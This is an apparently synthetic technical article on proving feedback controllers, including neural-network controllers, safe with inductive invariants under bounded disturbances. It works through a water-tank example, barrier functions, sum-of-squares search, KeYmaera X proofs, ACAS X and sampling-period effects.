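# Proving Learned Controllers Safe with Inductive Invariants When Disturbance Bounds Are Uncertain

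## Physical plants, disturbances and inductive invariants

A feedback controller measures the state of a physical system at regular intervals and computes an input that steers the system towards a target. Cruise control, autopilots and automatic insulin pumps all work this way. Control engineers call the physical system the *plant*. The plant and controller running together form the *closed loop*. Engineers traditionally write the controller as a formula or a short program, but a newer practice is to train a neural network instead. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) mentions cooling towers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and advisory systems for pilots as examples.

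A trained network can pass every test and still push the plant towards danger from a state that nobody tried. The plant is also subject to *disturbances*, which are influences that the controller does not choose, such as wind pushing an aircraft, a hill slowing a car, or small errors in the equations that describe either one. A safety proof therefore has to show that the closed loop behaves as desired in every scenario that the environment can produce. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan pose this general problem in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*. One of their examples is the artificial pancreas, where the plant is a patient's body, the controller sets the insulin dose, and meals are among the disturbances.

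Such a proof usually uses an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that includes every starting state and no dangerous state, and that the system cannot leave while the disturbances stay within an assumed bound. If such a set exists, the system stays safe as long as the disturbances stay within that bound.

### A tank, a pump and three conditions

A water tank is enough to show all of this in numbers. Its state x is the error in the water level, in centimetres, so x = 3 means that the water stands 3 cm too high. Once per step the controller reads x and sets a pump, which can raise or lower the level by at most 1 cm before the next reading. Everything else that moves the level during that step goes into a single number w: people drawing water, rain, a leak, a pump that delivers a little less than the controller ordered. The next error x' is then

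x' = x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ W.

W is the *disturbance bound*. The tank overflows or runs dry once the error passes 10 cm, so the *safe set* is the interval [-10, 10]. The hand-designed controller is u = -0.5x, clipped to [-1, 1]. It removes half the error at each step when the error is at most 2 cm, and runs the pump at full power otherwise. A network trained for the same job would replace this formula with another function from x to u.

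Zhou and Tripakis (2024), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, give three conditions that make a set S an inductive invariant strong enough to prove safety:

- Every starting state lies in S.
- From every state in S, under every allowed disturbance, the next state lies in S again. This is the *inductive step*.
- Every state in S is safe.

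The proof is by induction over time. The state starts in S, and whenever it is in S at one step it is in S at the next, so it never leaves. Control theorists use the term "robust positively invariant set" for a set that satisfies the inductive step and contains only safe states. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, write these two requirements as F(S) ⊆ S ⊆ X, where F(S) is the set of states the system can reach from S in one step and X is the safe set.

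For the tank, we can tell whether an interval [-c, c] passes the inductive step by checking only its ends, because a higher level before the step always gives a higher level after it under the same disturbance. By symmetry, checking one end is enough.

If c is at most 2, the pump removes half of c and the worst disturbance adds W, so the next level is at most 0.5c + W. This is no more than c exactly when c ≥ 2W. If c is larger than 2, the pump removes its full 1 cm, so the next level is at most c - 1 + W, which is no more than c exactly when W ≤ 1.

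So for any W up to 1, every interval from [-2W, 2W] up to the whole safe interval [-10, 10] is invariant. With W = 0.6, the smallest of these is [-1.2, 1.2]. At its upper edge, the pump lowers the level to 0.6, and the worst disturbance raises it back to exactly 1.2. If W is above 1, the pump cannot cancel the worst disturbance even at full power, so no interval of this kind is invariant.

The factor of 2 is the sum of a geometric series. If the level starts at zero and the disturbance pushes it up by W at every step, it goes to W, then 1.5W, then 1.75W, and approaches 2W without passing it. Wang and Axehill prove the general version for stable linear systems, which is that the states that disturbances can reach from the origin, taken to the limit, form the smallest closed invariant set. They also give a shortcut. If the closed loop shrinks a suitable set around the origin by a factor λ at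 each step, and the disturbance is at most ν times the size of that set, then the set scaled by ν/(1 - λ) is invariant, provided that the scaled set is safe. The tank's law is linear as long as |x| ≤ 2, and with λ = 0.5 and ν = W the formula gives 2W.

The choice of interval depends on the starting states and on how much slack, or *margin*, one wants. If the tank may start 7 cm too high, the interval must reach at least to 7. With W = 0.6, the interval [-1.2, 1.2] has no margin, while [-10, 10] has a margin of 0.4 cm because the worst next level from its edge is 9.6.

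### True of every reachable state, yet not inductive

Computer scientists call a statement an *invariant* if it holds in every state the system can reach from its starting states. Being inductive is a stricter property, and much of the work in this field arises because an invariant may not be inductive.

Suppose the tank starts at zero error with W = 0.6. The error then never exceeds 1.2 cm, so the statement "the error is never between 3 and 5 cm" is true. It still fails the inductive step, which covers every state that satisfies the statement, including states the tank never reaches. One such state is x = 5.5. From there the pump removes 1 cm, and with no disturbance the error becomes 4.5 cm, which is inside the forbidden band.

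A state such as 5.5 is called a *counterexample to induction*. Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CIll* that if the statement is an invariant, every such state must be unreachable, since otherwise the system could reach it and then violate the statement. The remedy is to prove a stronger statement, such as |x| ≤ 1.2, which holds in the starting state, passes the inductive step, and implies that the level is never between 3 and 5.

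*CIll* gives an example with the same structure from digital hardware. A small circuit adds the same three inputs in two different orders, over two clock cycles, and stores the results in registers d1 and d2. The statement d1 = d2 always holds, but induction alone can't prove it, because a state with equal results but different partial sums satisfies the statement and leads to a violation one cycle later. The induction succeeds when the prover adds the statement that the partial sums agree.

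When a physical system has momentum, the safety property may not be inductive. Daggitt and colleagues consider a classic problem in which a car drives along a straight road in a crosswind. In their model, the car's next sideways position is its current position plus its sideways velocity plus the wind speed. The property to prove is that the car is on the road, but this is not inductive, because a car at the edge that is drifting outwards will leave the road at the next step. An inductive set has to limit the sideways velocity as well as the position. The tank's whole safe interval is invariant because the tank has no momentum.

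### Fixed controllers and controlled invariant sets

The discussion so far has concerned one particular controller, but a weaker notion of invariance requires only that a suitable input exist. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) defines both. A set is *robust control invariant* (also called a controlled invariant set) if for every state in it there is some permitted input that keeps the next state in the set for all disturbances in W. It is robust invariant under a fixed controller if, for every state in the set, the input that controller computes does so.

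The tank shows how the two differ. With W = 0.6, the interval [-0.6, 0.6] is a controlled invariant set, because from any x in it the pump could apply u = -x, which cancels the whole error and leaves only the new disturbance, at most 0.6 in magnitude. The hand-designed law removes only half the error. It takes 0.6 to 0.3, and the disturbance can then raise it to 0.9, outside the interval. The interval is therefore invariant under u = -x but not under the hand-designed law, although both respect the pump's limits.

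A controlled invariant set proves that the task is feasible, but proving that a particular learned controller is safe also requires checking the inputs its network produces. For example, at x = 10 with W = 0.6, any pump setting from -1 to -0.6 keeps the tank safe, but a network that outputs -0.5 can cause an overflow on the next step.

The definition also specifies whether the controller knows the disturbance when it picks its input. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, use the standard arrangement, in which the controller knows the state but not the coming disturbance. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) gives a separate definition for disturbances that the controller can measure beforehand. With a meter on the tank's inflow and outflow, the pump could cancel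 every w by setting u = -w, and for W up to 1 the single point x = 0 would be a controlled invariant set. Without the meter, the smallest interval around zero that a controller can keep x within is [-W, W].

### Unlimited time and fixed horizons

Engineers have two other common ways to examine a closed loop, simulation and reachability analysis.

Simulation runs the model from chosen starting states with chosen disturbances. It is good at finding failures but cannot prove that there are none. For the tank with W = 0.6, if each w is drawn uniformly at random from [-0.6, 0.6], the level error settles to a standard deviation of 0.4 cm and comes near 1.2 cm only after a long streak of strong disturbances in one direction. Someone who looked at a few hundred runs could easily conclude, wrongly, that the level stays within 1 cm.

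Reachability analysis tracks sets of states instead of single runs. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the basic method for neural networks. Computing the exact set of next states is intractable in general, so the software computes a slightly larger set that is guaranteed to contain them, then repeats the step from that set. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe up to the last step computed, for every starting state and disturbance included in the analysis.

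A guarantee of that kind covers only the steps up to its horizon. Suppose the tank's pump is broken, so u = 0 at every step. If the level starts at zero and W = 0.6, it cannot pass 10 cm within 16 steps, because 16 disturbances of 0.6 cm add up to 9.6 cm. A 16-step analysis would therefore certify a controller that does nothing. The inductive step for [-10, 10] fails for this controller, because at x = 10 with no pumping, any upward disturbance takes the level out of the interval.

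Extending the horizon creates another difficulty, because the excess in each enlarged set carries into the next. Consider a crude calculation for the working tank, with W = 0.2 and a start anywhere in [-1, 1]. If the software records only the ranges of x and u, and not that u opposes x, it must allow for the pump pushing the wrong way. The computed bound on |x| then grows from 1 to 1.7, 2.75 and 3.95, and passes 10 at the ninth step, while the true bound shrinks from 1 to 0.7 to 0.55. Real software tracks such relations far better, but some excess can still accumulate.

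*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes that year's round of an annual comparison of these programs. It covered four programs and 12 benchmark problems with neural-network controllers, over time windows from 0.4 seconds for a double pendulum to 40 seconds for a spacecraft docking task. One program, CORA, took about 3 seconds to prove that a car under cruise control would not come too close to a braking car ahead of it during the next 5 seconds. On the docking task, the simulated runs looked stable, but the computed reachable set "explodes over time", and CORA reached no verdict.

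An inductive proof avoids the build-up because it computes only one step. It encloses all the states that can follow from any state in S and checks that this enclosure, however rough, fits inside S. If it does, then by induction every trajectory that starts in S stays in S. But someone must first find S, which Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan call typically very difficult to automate.

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) carry out such a proof for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys at high concentrations. Their invariant is that the concentration in the blood stays at or below a safe limit. The inductive step requires that a dose chosen when the concentration is c adds, at its peak, at most the limit minus c. They check this property with a network verifier, then do the induction over any number of doses in a proof assistant, a program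 that checks formal mathematical proofs.

### The premise about disturbances

Each of these guarantees is conditional on the disturbances. If every disturbance stays within the bound, then the state stays safe. In their theorem about the car, Daggitt and colleagues explicitly assume that the wind shifts by no more than 1 unit per unit of time and that the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25, and they prove that the car then never leaves the road. The assumption about the wind bounds only its rate of change, so the wind in the model can grow arbitrarily strong if it does so gradually.

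The guarantee is useful because it holds for every sequence of disturbances within the bound W. The proof for the tank uses no probabilities, and it covers disturbances that are random, constant, or chosen at each step by an opponent who can see the water level. But the disturbance must stay within the bound at every step. With W = 0.6, a single push of 0.9 cm at the upper edge of [-1.2, 1.2] carries the level to 1.5, and the theorem about that interval no longer applies.

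Besides weather, the premise covers errors in the equipment and the model. A pump that can miss its setting by 10 per cent may account for 0.1 cm of W, and a level sensor that is off by 0.25 cm can account for another 0.125 cm, because the control law halves the sensor's error. The vancomycin proof treats the patient's rates of absorbing and eliminating the drug as known numbers and has no disturbance term for errors in them, so the theorem does not cover a patient who clears the drug more slowly than those numbers imply.

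Overestimating the disturbance bound W has different consequences from underestimating it. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) includes the general fact that a controlled invariant set remains one when the set of disturbances shrinks, and the same holds for a fixed controller. A proof for W = 0.6 therefore remains valid if the true disturbances never exceed 0.3. However, too large an overestimate can make a proof impossible. Trodden and colleagues study how controlled invariant sets can shrink and finally vanish as the disturbance set grows, after which no controller can guarantee safety. Assuming W = 1.1 for the tank as a precaution rules out a safety proof, even if the real disturbances are mild.

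The value of W has to come from outside the induction. For the tank, that would mean flow records, the pump's data sheet and someone's judgement about how bad a leak could get.

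## Proving an invariant for a hand-designed controller

Once an engineer has chosen W, the remaining work is to find a set S and prove that it passes the inductive step. A few lines of algebra did both for the tank, but plants with more state variables or nonlinear equations need more elaborate methods. There are four well-established ones: an engineer can shrink the safe set by computer until it stops changing, write down a function whose level set is an invariant, have an optimiser search for such a function, or prove a candidate invariant in a formal logic.

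### Shrinking the safe set

Set iteration starts with the whole safe set and discards states from which the plant can't be kept inside it. The algorithm takes a model of the plant, the safe set X, the disturbance set, and either a controller or the range of inputs that a controller may use. The first round removes every state from which some allowed disturbance could force the plant out of X in one step. Each later round removes the states from which a disturbance could force the plant into the part already removed. If a round removes nothing, the remaining set is invariant. It is also the largest invariant set inside X, because the algorithm discards only states from which the disturbance can force an exit.

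Bertsekas introduced this iteration in 1972. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets* (2016) writes it as R₀ = X and Rᵢ₊₁ = pre(Rᵢ) ∩ X, where pre(R) is the set of states for which some permitted input puts the next state in R whatever the disturbance. To analyse a particular controller, we replace "some permitted input" with the input that controller computes. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveys the literature on invariant sets.

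For the tank with its hand-designed controller and W = 1.1, the first round cuts the interval to [-9.9, 9.9], because at x = 10 the pump removes 1 cm and the worst disturbance adds 1.1 cm. The next round leaves [-9.8, 9.8], and after 84 rounds nothing is left. This rules out invariants of every shape for this W, not only the intervals ruled out by the earlier algebra.

The iteration may never stop. Suppose a different plant doubles its error at every step, so that the next error is 2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.4. Starting from [-10, 10], the computed bounds are 10, 5.3, 2.95, 1.775 and so on, approaching 0.6 without ever reaching it. None of these intervals is invariant. For example, from x = 1.775, the worst disturbance moves the error to 2.95 even with the best input. If the computation is halted early, the resulting interval contains the largest invariant set but can't be used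 to prove safety, because it isn't invariant itself.

Working outwards from a small invariant set avoids this problem. In the same example, [-0.4, 0.4] is a controlled invariant set because the controller can cancel 2x completely from any state in it. Repeatedly adding the states from which the controller can reach the current interval in one step gives [-0.5, 0.5], then [-0.55, 0.55], then [-0.575, 0.575]. Each interval is a controlled invariant set, so the engineer can stop after any round. The upper endpoint's distance from its limit of 0.6 halves each round. *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets* (2022) gives a mild condition under which, for linear plants with disturbances, the growing sets converge exponentially fast to the largest controlled invariant set.

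The other limit is the size of each intermediate set's description. If the plant is linear and the sets involved have flat sides, each intermediate set is a polyhedron, which a computer stores as a list of linear inequalities. *Polyhedral control design* (Houska, Müller and Villanueva, 2025) reports that current methods can handle polyhedra with thousands or even millions of facets. But the number of inequalities needed to closely approximate a convex set generally grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

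One way to make the computation finish is to compute the complement of the invariant set, rounding it up as it grows. *Infinite Horizon Safety Controller Synthesis through Disjunctive Polyhedral Abstract Interpretation* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) does this by collecting the states from which the disturbance can drive the plant out of the safe set whatever the controller does. Rounding up may discard some states from which the controller could keep the plant safe, but once the enlarged set stops growing, everything outside it is a controlled invariant set. The paper's benchmarks had at most six state variables.

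### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Instead of computing a set, an engineer can propose a function of the state and check a few inequalities about it. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, do this for plants in continuous time, where the state changes at the rate f(x, d) and d is the disturbance. A differentiable function h is a barrier function if it meets these conditions:

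- h(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- h(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- At every state x and for every allowed disturbance d, the rate of change of h, which is ∇h(x)·f(x, d), is at most zero.

Since h starts at or below zero and cannot rise, the plant never reaches an unsafe state. The set where h ≤ 0 is the invariant, and the proof doesn't require computing any trajectories. The disturbance d appears only in the last condition, which must hold for the worst d at each state.

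That condition can rule out every polynomial h even when the system is safe. Consider a continuous version of the tank, in which the pump adjusts all the time and the level error x changes at the rate -0.5x + d, with |d| ≤ 0.6. When |x| is below 1.2, the disturbance can push the level either way. If h had a slope there, one direction would make h increase, so h must be flat between -1.2 and 1.2. Only constant polynomials are flat on an interval, so no polynomial meets the conditions, although the tank is safe.

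Prajna and Jadbabaie also state a version that checks the rate of change of h only where h = 0. This allows h to rise inside the invariant, but the condition as stated is slightly too weak. For example, if x increases at a constant rate of 1 and h = x³, the rate of change of h is 3x², which is zero at x = 0. The condition holds, but h still goes from negative to positive. Requiring the rate to be strictly negative where h = 0 prevents this. For the tank, we can then use h = x² - c², whose rate of change is at most -x² + 1.2|x|. This is negative at |x| = c for any c above 1.2.

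Another repair is to pick a constant λ > 0 and require that h's rate of change be at most -λh everywhere. Inside the invariant, where h is negative, h may then rise, but its maximum rate shrinks to zero as h approaches zero.

A Lyapunov function V shows that the state also moves towards its target. V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and without disturbances it must decrease everywhere except at the target. A persistent disturbance makes that impossible, so V must instead decrease, under the worst disturbance, whenever it exceeds some threshold. For the tank, V = x² decreases whenever |x| > 1.2. If the tank's level starts 2 cm too high, the error therefore shrinks towards [-1.2, 1.2], whereas a barrier function for the interval [-2, 2] guarantees only that the error never exceeds 2 cm.

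The barrier conditions above allow the disturbance to change arbitrarily fast within its bound. When the disturbance also has a known rate bound, Prajna and Jadbabaie let h depend on d as well as x, and add a term to h's rate of change to account for changes in d. An unknown but constant parameter, such as the speed at which a patient clears a drug, is then a disturbance with a rate bound of zero. Their method can also replace the bound on d at each moment with a bound on a quantity accumulated over time, which helps describe parts of the plant that the model leaves out. When the disturbance is described only by probabilities, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007) computes an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

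### Searching with sums of squares

The proof still requires finding h, which a computer can often do if the plant's equations are polynomials and polynomial inequalities describe the relevant sets.

The method relies on the fact that a polynomial written as a sum of squares can't be negative. Take the continuous tank again, with h = x² - 1.44 and λ = 0.5. The condition on the rate of change of h is that

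0.5x² - 2xd + 0.72 ≥ 0 whenever d² ≤ 0.36.

The left-hand side equals 0.5(x - 2d)² + 2(0.36 - d²), which readers can check by multiplying out the brackets. The first term is never negative because it contains a square, and the second is non-negative for every allowed disturbance, so the condition holds. This proves that [-1.2, 1.2] is an invariant, the same interval as in the discrete-time calculation.

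To find such a proof automatically, the engineer chooses a maximum degree and writes h as a sum of monomials with unknown coefficients. The number 2 in front of (0.36 - d²) is also unknown at the start, and in larger problems it becomes a polynomial that must itself be a sum of squares. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals ZᵀQZ for some list of monomials Z and positive semidefinite matrix Q. The search is then a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that standard solvers handle. By contrast, deciding whether an arbitrary polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard.

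The search stays convex only if the unknowns never multiply each other, which is true of the original conditions and of the version with a fixed λ. The version that checks only the boundary multiplies two unknowns, h and a multiplier, so Prajna and Jadbabaie solve it iteratively, starting from a solution to the stricter conditions.

For a fixed degree, the amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of state variables, but it can still become large. A polynomial of degree 4 in 6 variables needs a matrix Q with 28 rows. With 20 variables, Q needs 231 rows at degree 4 and 10,626 at degree 8. A failed search is inconclusive, since a certificate may exist at a higher degree, and some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares at all. Because solvers use rounded arithmetic, a careful user checks the resulting identity exactly or leaves enough slack to absorb the rounding.

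### Hybrid programs and the braking invariant

Many controllers make discrete decisions about a plant that moves continuously. The theorem prover KeYmaera X implements *differential dynamic logic*, a formal logic for proving statements about such systems. The user describes the closed loop as a *hybrid program*, which combines ordinary program steps with differential equations.

Consider a car approaching an obstacle. Let p be the gap in metres, c the closing speed, A the car's maximum acceleration and B its braking power, meaning the deceleration at full braking. A simple controller either accelerates or brakes fully:

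( ((?far; a := A) ∪ a := -B); t := 0; {p' = -c, c' = a, t' = 1 & c ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T} )*

The assignment a := A sets the acceleration, and ∪ means that either branch may run. The test ?far discards any run in which "far" is false, so the car may accelerate only when it is true. The braces contain the differential equations, in which a prime marks a rate of change, followed by limits on how long they may run. Here the car never reverses, and at most T seconds pass before the controller acts again. The star repeats everything any number of times. Hybrid programs can also contain x := *, which gives x an arbitrary value. Adding a test after it can model a disturbance within a bound.

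The proof must show that the gap is still non-negative after every possible run. *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule for loops. The user supplies a *loop invariant*, and the prover creates three proof obligations, which are the conditions for an inductive invariant written as formulas: the loop invariant holds before the loop starts, each run of the loop body preserves it, and it implies the safety property. The prover breaks these formulas down by fixed rules until only statements about real numbers remain, and passes these to an algorithm that can decide them.

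As with the car in the crosswind, the safety property itself, here p ≥ 0, is not inductive. The right invariant comes from following full braking to the end. While the car brakes, p falls at the rate c, and c falls at the rate B. The quantity c²/(2B) therefore changes at the rate 2c·(-B)/(2B) = -c, exactly as p does, so p - c²/(2B) stays constant. When the car stops, c is zero and the remaining gap equals that constant. The car can avoid the obstacle by braking if and only if

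p ≥ c²/(2B).

With a gap of 50 m, a closing speed of 20 m/s and a braking power of 5 m/s², the car needs 400/10 = 40 m and stops with 10 m to spare. The braking power is an assumption about the road and the tyres. If a wet road reduces it to 4 m/s², the car needs the full 50 m, and at any lower value it hits the obstacle.

The braking branch preserves the invariant by the calculation above. For the accelerating branch, "far" must guarantee that the invariant still holds after T seconds at full acceleration, so it depends on the time between control updates. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) derives both formulas automatically for a train that must stop before a given point. It first replaces the loop with braking forever, which leaves one differential equation to analyse, and obtains the braking invariant with a strict inequality. It then works out when each action preserves that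 invariant. These conditions give a control envelope, which covers every controller that chooses only permitted actions. Replacing the loop misses no safe states here, because if braking forever can't stop the train in time, no other strategy can. For plants where the controller has to switch between actions, the program allows a limited number of switches and may miss some safe states.

The proof keeps A, B and T as symbols, so it covers every car that satisfies the model. But it can still be worthless if the environment is modelled carelessly. Selvaraj and colleagues give an example in which a faulty controller passes. Their model assumes that an obstacle never appears closer than the car's braking distance, which is reasonable, since no controller could avoid a collision otherwise. But the model applies this assumption again in every loop. The controller checks only that accelerating for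 one second won't bring the car to the obstacle. Starting from rest 1 m away, the car accelerates at 1.8 m/s² and a second later is 0.1 m from the obstacle, moving at 1.8 m/s. Braking at the assumed 3 m/s², it needs 0.54 m to stop. The assumption excludes every run in which the obstacle stays where it is, so the only runs left to check are those in which it moves out of the way. KeYmaera X therefore accepts the proof, with "the car has not passed the obstacle" as the invariant.

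The fix is to require an invariant that implies the assumption about the environment, so here it must include the braking distance. Selvaraj and colleagues prove a general form of this condition in KeYmaera X. The example matters for disturbance bounds because a bound that depends on the state can tighten unnoticed just when the controller has made a mistake.

### Safe regions for aircraft advisories

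The ACAS X project applied this kind of proof to an industrial system. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for airliners that the US Federal Aviation Administration began developing to replace TCAS, the existing system. It tells the pilot to climb, descend or avoid doing either, but never to turn. Its core is a large table of scores, which a computer optimised to make collisions unlikely while disturbing pilots as little as possible.

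The table divides the state space into about 29 million regions, too many for a direct proof. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) instead proves where each type of advice is safe to give. In its model, a collision means that the two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. When the advice is to climb, the worst a complying pilot can do is accelerate downwards until the reaction time runs out, pull up as gently as the rules permit, and then climb at exactly the advised rate. Every other complying flight path lies on or above this one. An intruder that stays below or to the side of the danger zone around this path therefore cannot collide with a complying aircraft.

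The team proved in KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X that if every piece of advice satisfies its region's formula, no collision ever occurs, however often the advice changes. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The pilot starts to comply within a fixed delay, typically 5 seconds, and with at least a minimum vertical acceleration, typically a quarter of gravity. For advice that strengthens earlier advice, the typical values are 3 seconds and a third of gravity.
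- Before complying, the pilot may accelerate up or down within a limit.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, neither turning nor changing its rate of climb.
- The pilot's own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed.

The proof treats both the pilot's behaviour and the intruder's acceleration as disturbances, with a wide bound on the first and a bound of zero on the second. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, later returned to the problem because such severe restrictions on the intruder limit what the earlier proofs guarantee in real encounters.

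*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) then compared the proved regions with the actual table, checking its advice at all 648,591,384,375 grid points and assuming a 3-second delay. At 2.3 per cent of the points, the table's advice failed the test although some other advice would have passed. The remaining 97.7 per cent were not all proved safe, because they include points where no available advice passed.

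Some of the failures exposed a design flaw. In one, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing. If neither changes course, they pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advice is "do not climb", and a pilot who follows it levels off into the intruder's path and passes within 67 feet of its altitude. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the designers then began improving.

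Many other failures were false alarms. The proof assumed that the pilot would follow each piece of advice forever, but ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it later. When Jeannin and colleagues extended the proof to accept advice that a later instruction could still correct, the number of failures fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The comparison tested only the grid points and assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between those points and relies on imperfect sensors, so the comparison tests the table thoroughly but doesn't prove it safe.

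### Structure that a trained network lacks

All of these proofs use the way people design controllers. The tank's law has three straight pieces, never reverses the order of two levels, and treats high and low water alike, so checking one end of an interval was enough. The car has one action that is always the safest, so one differential equation yields its invariant. For ACAS X, a variable that is either +1 or -1 lets the same formulas cover climbing and descending, and a change of coordinates reduces the three-dimensional encounter to two dimensions. Even then, the arithmetic involved 18 variables, and simplifying it took most of the effort.

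A trained network rarely has any of these properties. In a common kind of network, each unit is either switched off or passes on a weighted sum of its inputs. With 100 such units there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, each with its own linear formula, although many combinations never occur. Ordinary training also doesn't ensure that the network responds in exactly opposite ways to a level 3 cm too low and one 3 cm too high, so a proof for one side doesn't cover the other. Finally, the network's output usually isn't a polynomial, so the engineer has to enclose the network in a polynomial approximation before using sum-of-squares programming.

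The ACAS X table also lacks simple structure, so the team proved the regions without referring to the table. Those regions also apply to advice from a network, but comparing a network with them requires a different method because a network has no grid points to enumerate.

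## Limits on how fast the state can change between control updates

The braking car's controller acts at least once every T seconds, and the car's safety depends on what can happen in that time. The same is true of any plant that a computer controls. The computer reads the state once per *sampling period* T and holds its chosen input constant until the next reading. The state keeps changing between readings, so an inductive step that covers only the states at the readings doesn't prove that the plant is safe between them.

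A car can leave its lane between two readings that are both safe. Suppose it is 0.1 m inside the edge and drifting outwards at 1 m/s, and the controller steers it back with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². At the next reading, one second later, the car is again 0.1 m inside the edge and moving inwards, but halfway between the readings it was 0.15 m over the edge. A similar problem can go unnoticed in the tank, because w is the net disturbance over a step. If rain adds 3 cm and people then draw 3 cm before the next reading, w is zero, even though the level may have left the safe range in between.

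A continuous-time proof has the opposite weakness, since it assumes that the controller reacts at every instant. Suppose the tank has no disturbances and uses a more aggressive law, u = -5x in cm/s, still capped at 1 cm/s. If the pump adjusts continuously, the error only shrinks, so [-0.2, 0.2] is an invariant. If the computer updates the pump every 0.5 s, then from x = 0.2 the pump drains at full power until the next update, and the error ends at -0.3, outside the interval. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, note that such counterexamples are easy to construct for controllers based on barrier functions.

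### Shrinking the trusted set

The simplest remedy is to bound how fast the state can change. If the state moves at most L per second and a reading is up to T seconds old, the true state lies within L × T of the reading. The engineer therefore treats the state as safe only when the reading is inside the safe set and at least L × T from its boundary.

If the tank's pump can move the level at up to 1 cm/s and disturbances can move it at up to 0.9 cm/s, then L is 1.9 cm/s, and a reading that is 0.5 s old can be off by up to 0.95 cm. As long as a reading is within 9.05 cm of the target, the tank can't overflow or run dry before the next reading. The controller must still keep every reading within [-9.05, 9.05], so the inductive step now applies to this smaller interval. It holds for the original hand-designed law, because at 9.05 the pump removes 0.5 cm in half a second and the disturbance adds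 at most 0.45 cm.

Once the engineer has proved that the next reading will also lie in the trusted set, half the shrinkage is enough, because every moment is within T/2 of either the last reading or the next. The tank then needs a shrinkage of only 0.475 cm.

The rule is crude because it ignores direction. The figure of 1.9 cm/s allows for the pump running at full power the wrong way. The hand-designed law never commands this when the level is near the edge, but an unchecked network might.

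### Stopping distance and the sampling period

For the car, the direction of motion is known, so the calculation can be exact. In the earlier example, the gap is 50 m, the closing speed is 20 m/s and the braking power is 5 m/s², so the car needs 40 m to stop. The controller must decide whether to coast until its next update. If the sampling period T is 1 s, coasting leaves a gap of 30 m, so the controller must not coast. If T is 0.1 s, coasting leaves 48 m and is allowed. The longest sampling period that permits coasting from this state is 0.5 s.

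For a general acceleration a, the gap after T seconds is p - cT - aT²/2 and the closing speed is c + aT. Substituting these into the braking invariant p ≥ c²/(2B) and rearranging gives

p ≥ c²/(2B) + (1 + a/B)(cT + aT²/2).

The first term is the car's current stopping distance, and the second is the extra distance it needs because the controller can't react for T seconds. With a = A, the inequality is the test "far" in the car's hybrid program. If A is 2 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs a gap of 69.4 m to accelerate when T = 1 s, but only 42.8 m when T = 0.1 s. The inequality assumes the car is still moving after T seconds. If gentle braking stops it sooner, the gap only has to cover the distance it travels before stopping, c²/(2|a|).

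Checking the invariant at the end of the interval is enough here. While the car accelerates at a, the quantity p - c²/(2B) changes at the rate -c(1 + a/B), which is never positive as long as a ≥ -B. So if the invariant holds at the end, it held throughout the interval.

Disturbances and slow updates both reduce the same safety margin. Suppose an unmeasured downhill slope can add up to 0.5 m/s² to the car's acceleration. In the worst case, coasting then means a = 0.5 m/s², and full braking slows the car at only 4.5 m/s². The gap needed for coasting rises from 42 m to 46.7 m at T = 0.1 s, and from 50 m to 55.6 m at T = 0.5 s. With a 50 m gap, coasting is therefore still safe at T = 0.1 s but no longer safe at T = 0.5 s.

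### Proving a sampled invariant in KeYmaera X

Most plants don't have such a convenient formula. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, use two conditions that work for sampled systems in general. Starting from any state in S, and holding any input that the control envelope permits there:

- the state is back in S at the next reading;
- the state stays in the safe set throughout the interval.

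The state may leave S between readings as long as it stays safe. This allows larger invariants than requiring the state to be in S at every instant. The envelope must also contain only inputs that the actuator can deliver.

To find S, a reachability tool searches for the largest set that meets these conditions, representing sets as *zonotopes*. A zonotope contains every point reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a number between -1 and 1. Such tools are fast, but they round their arithmetic, and no practical one has a complete proof of correctness. Hellwig and colleagues therefore treat the computed set as a candidate, convert its numbers to exact fractions, and use KeYmaera X to prove the rest.

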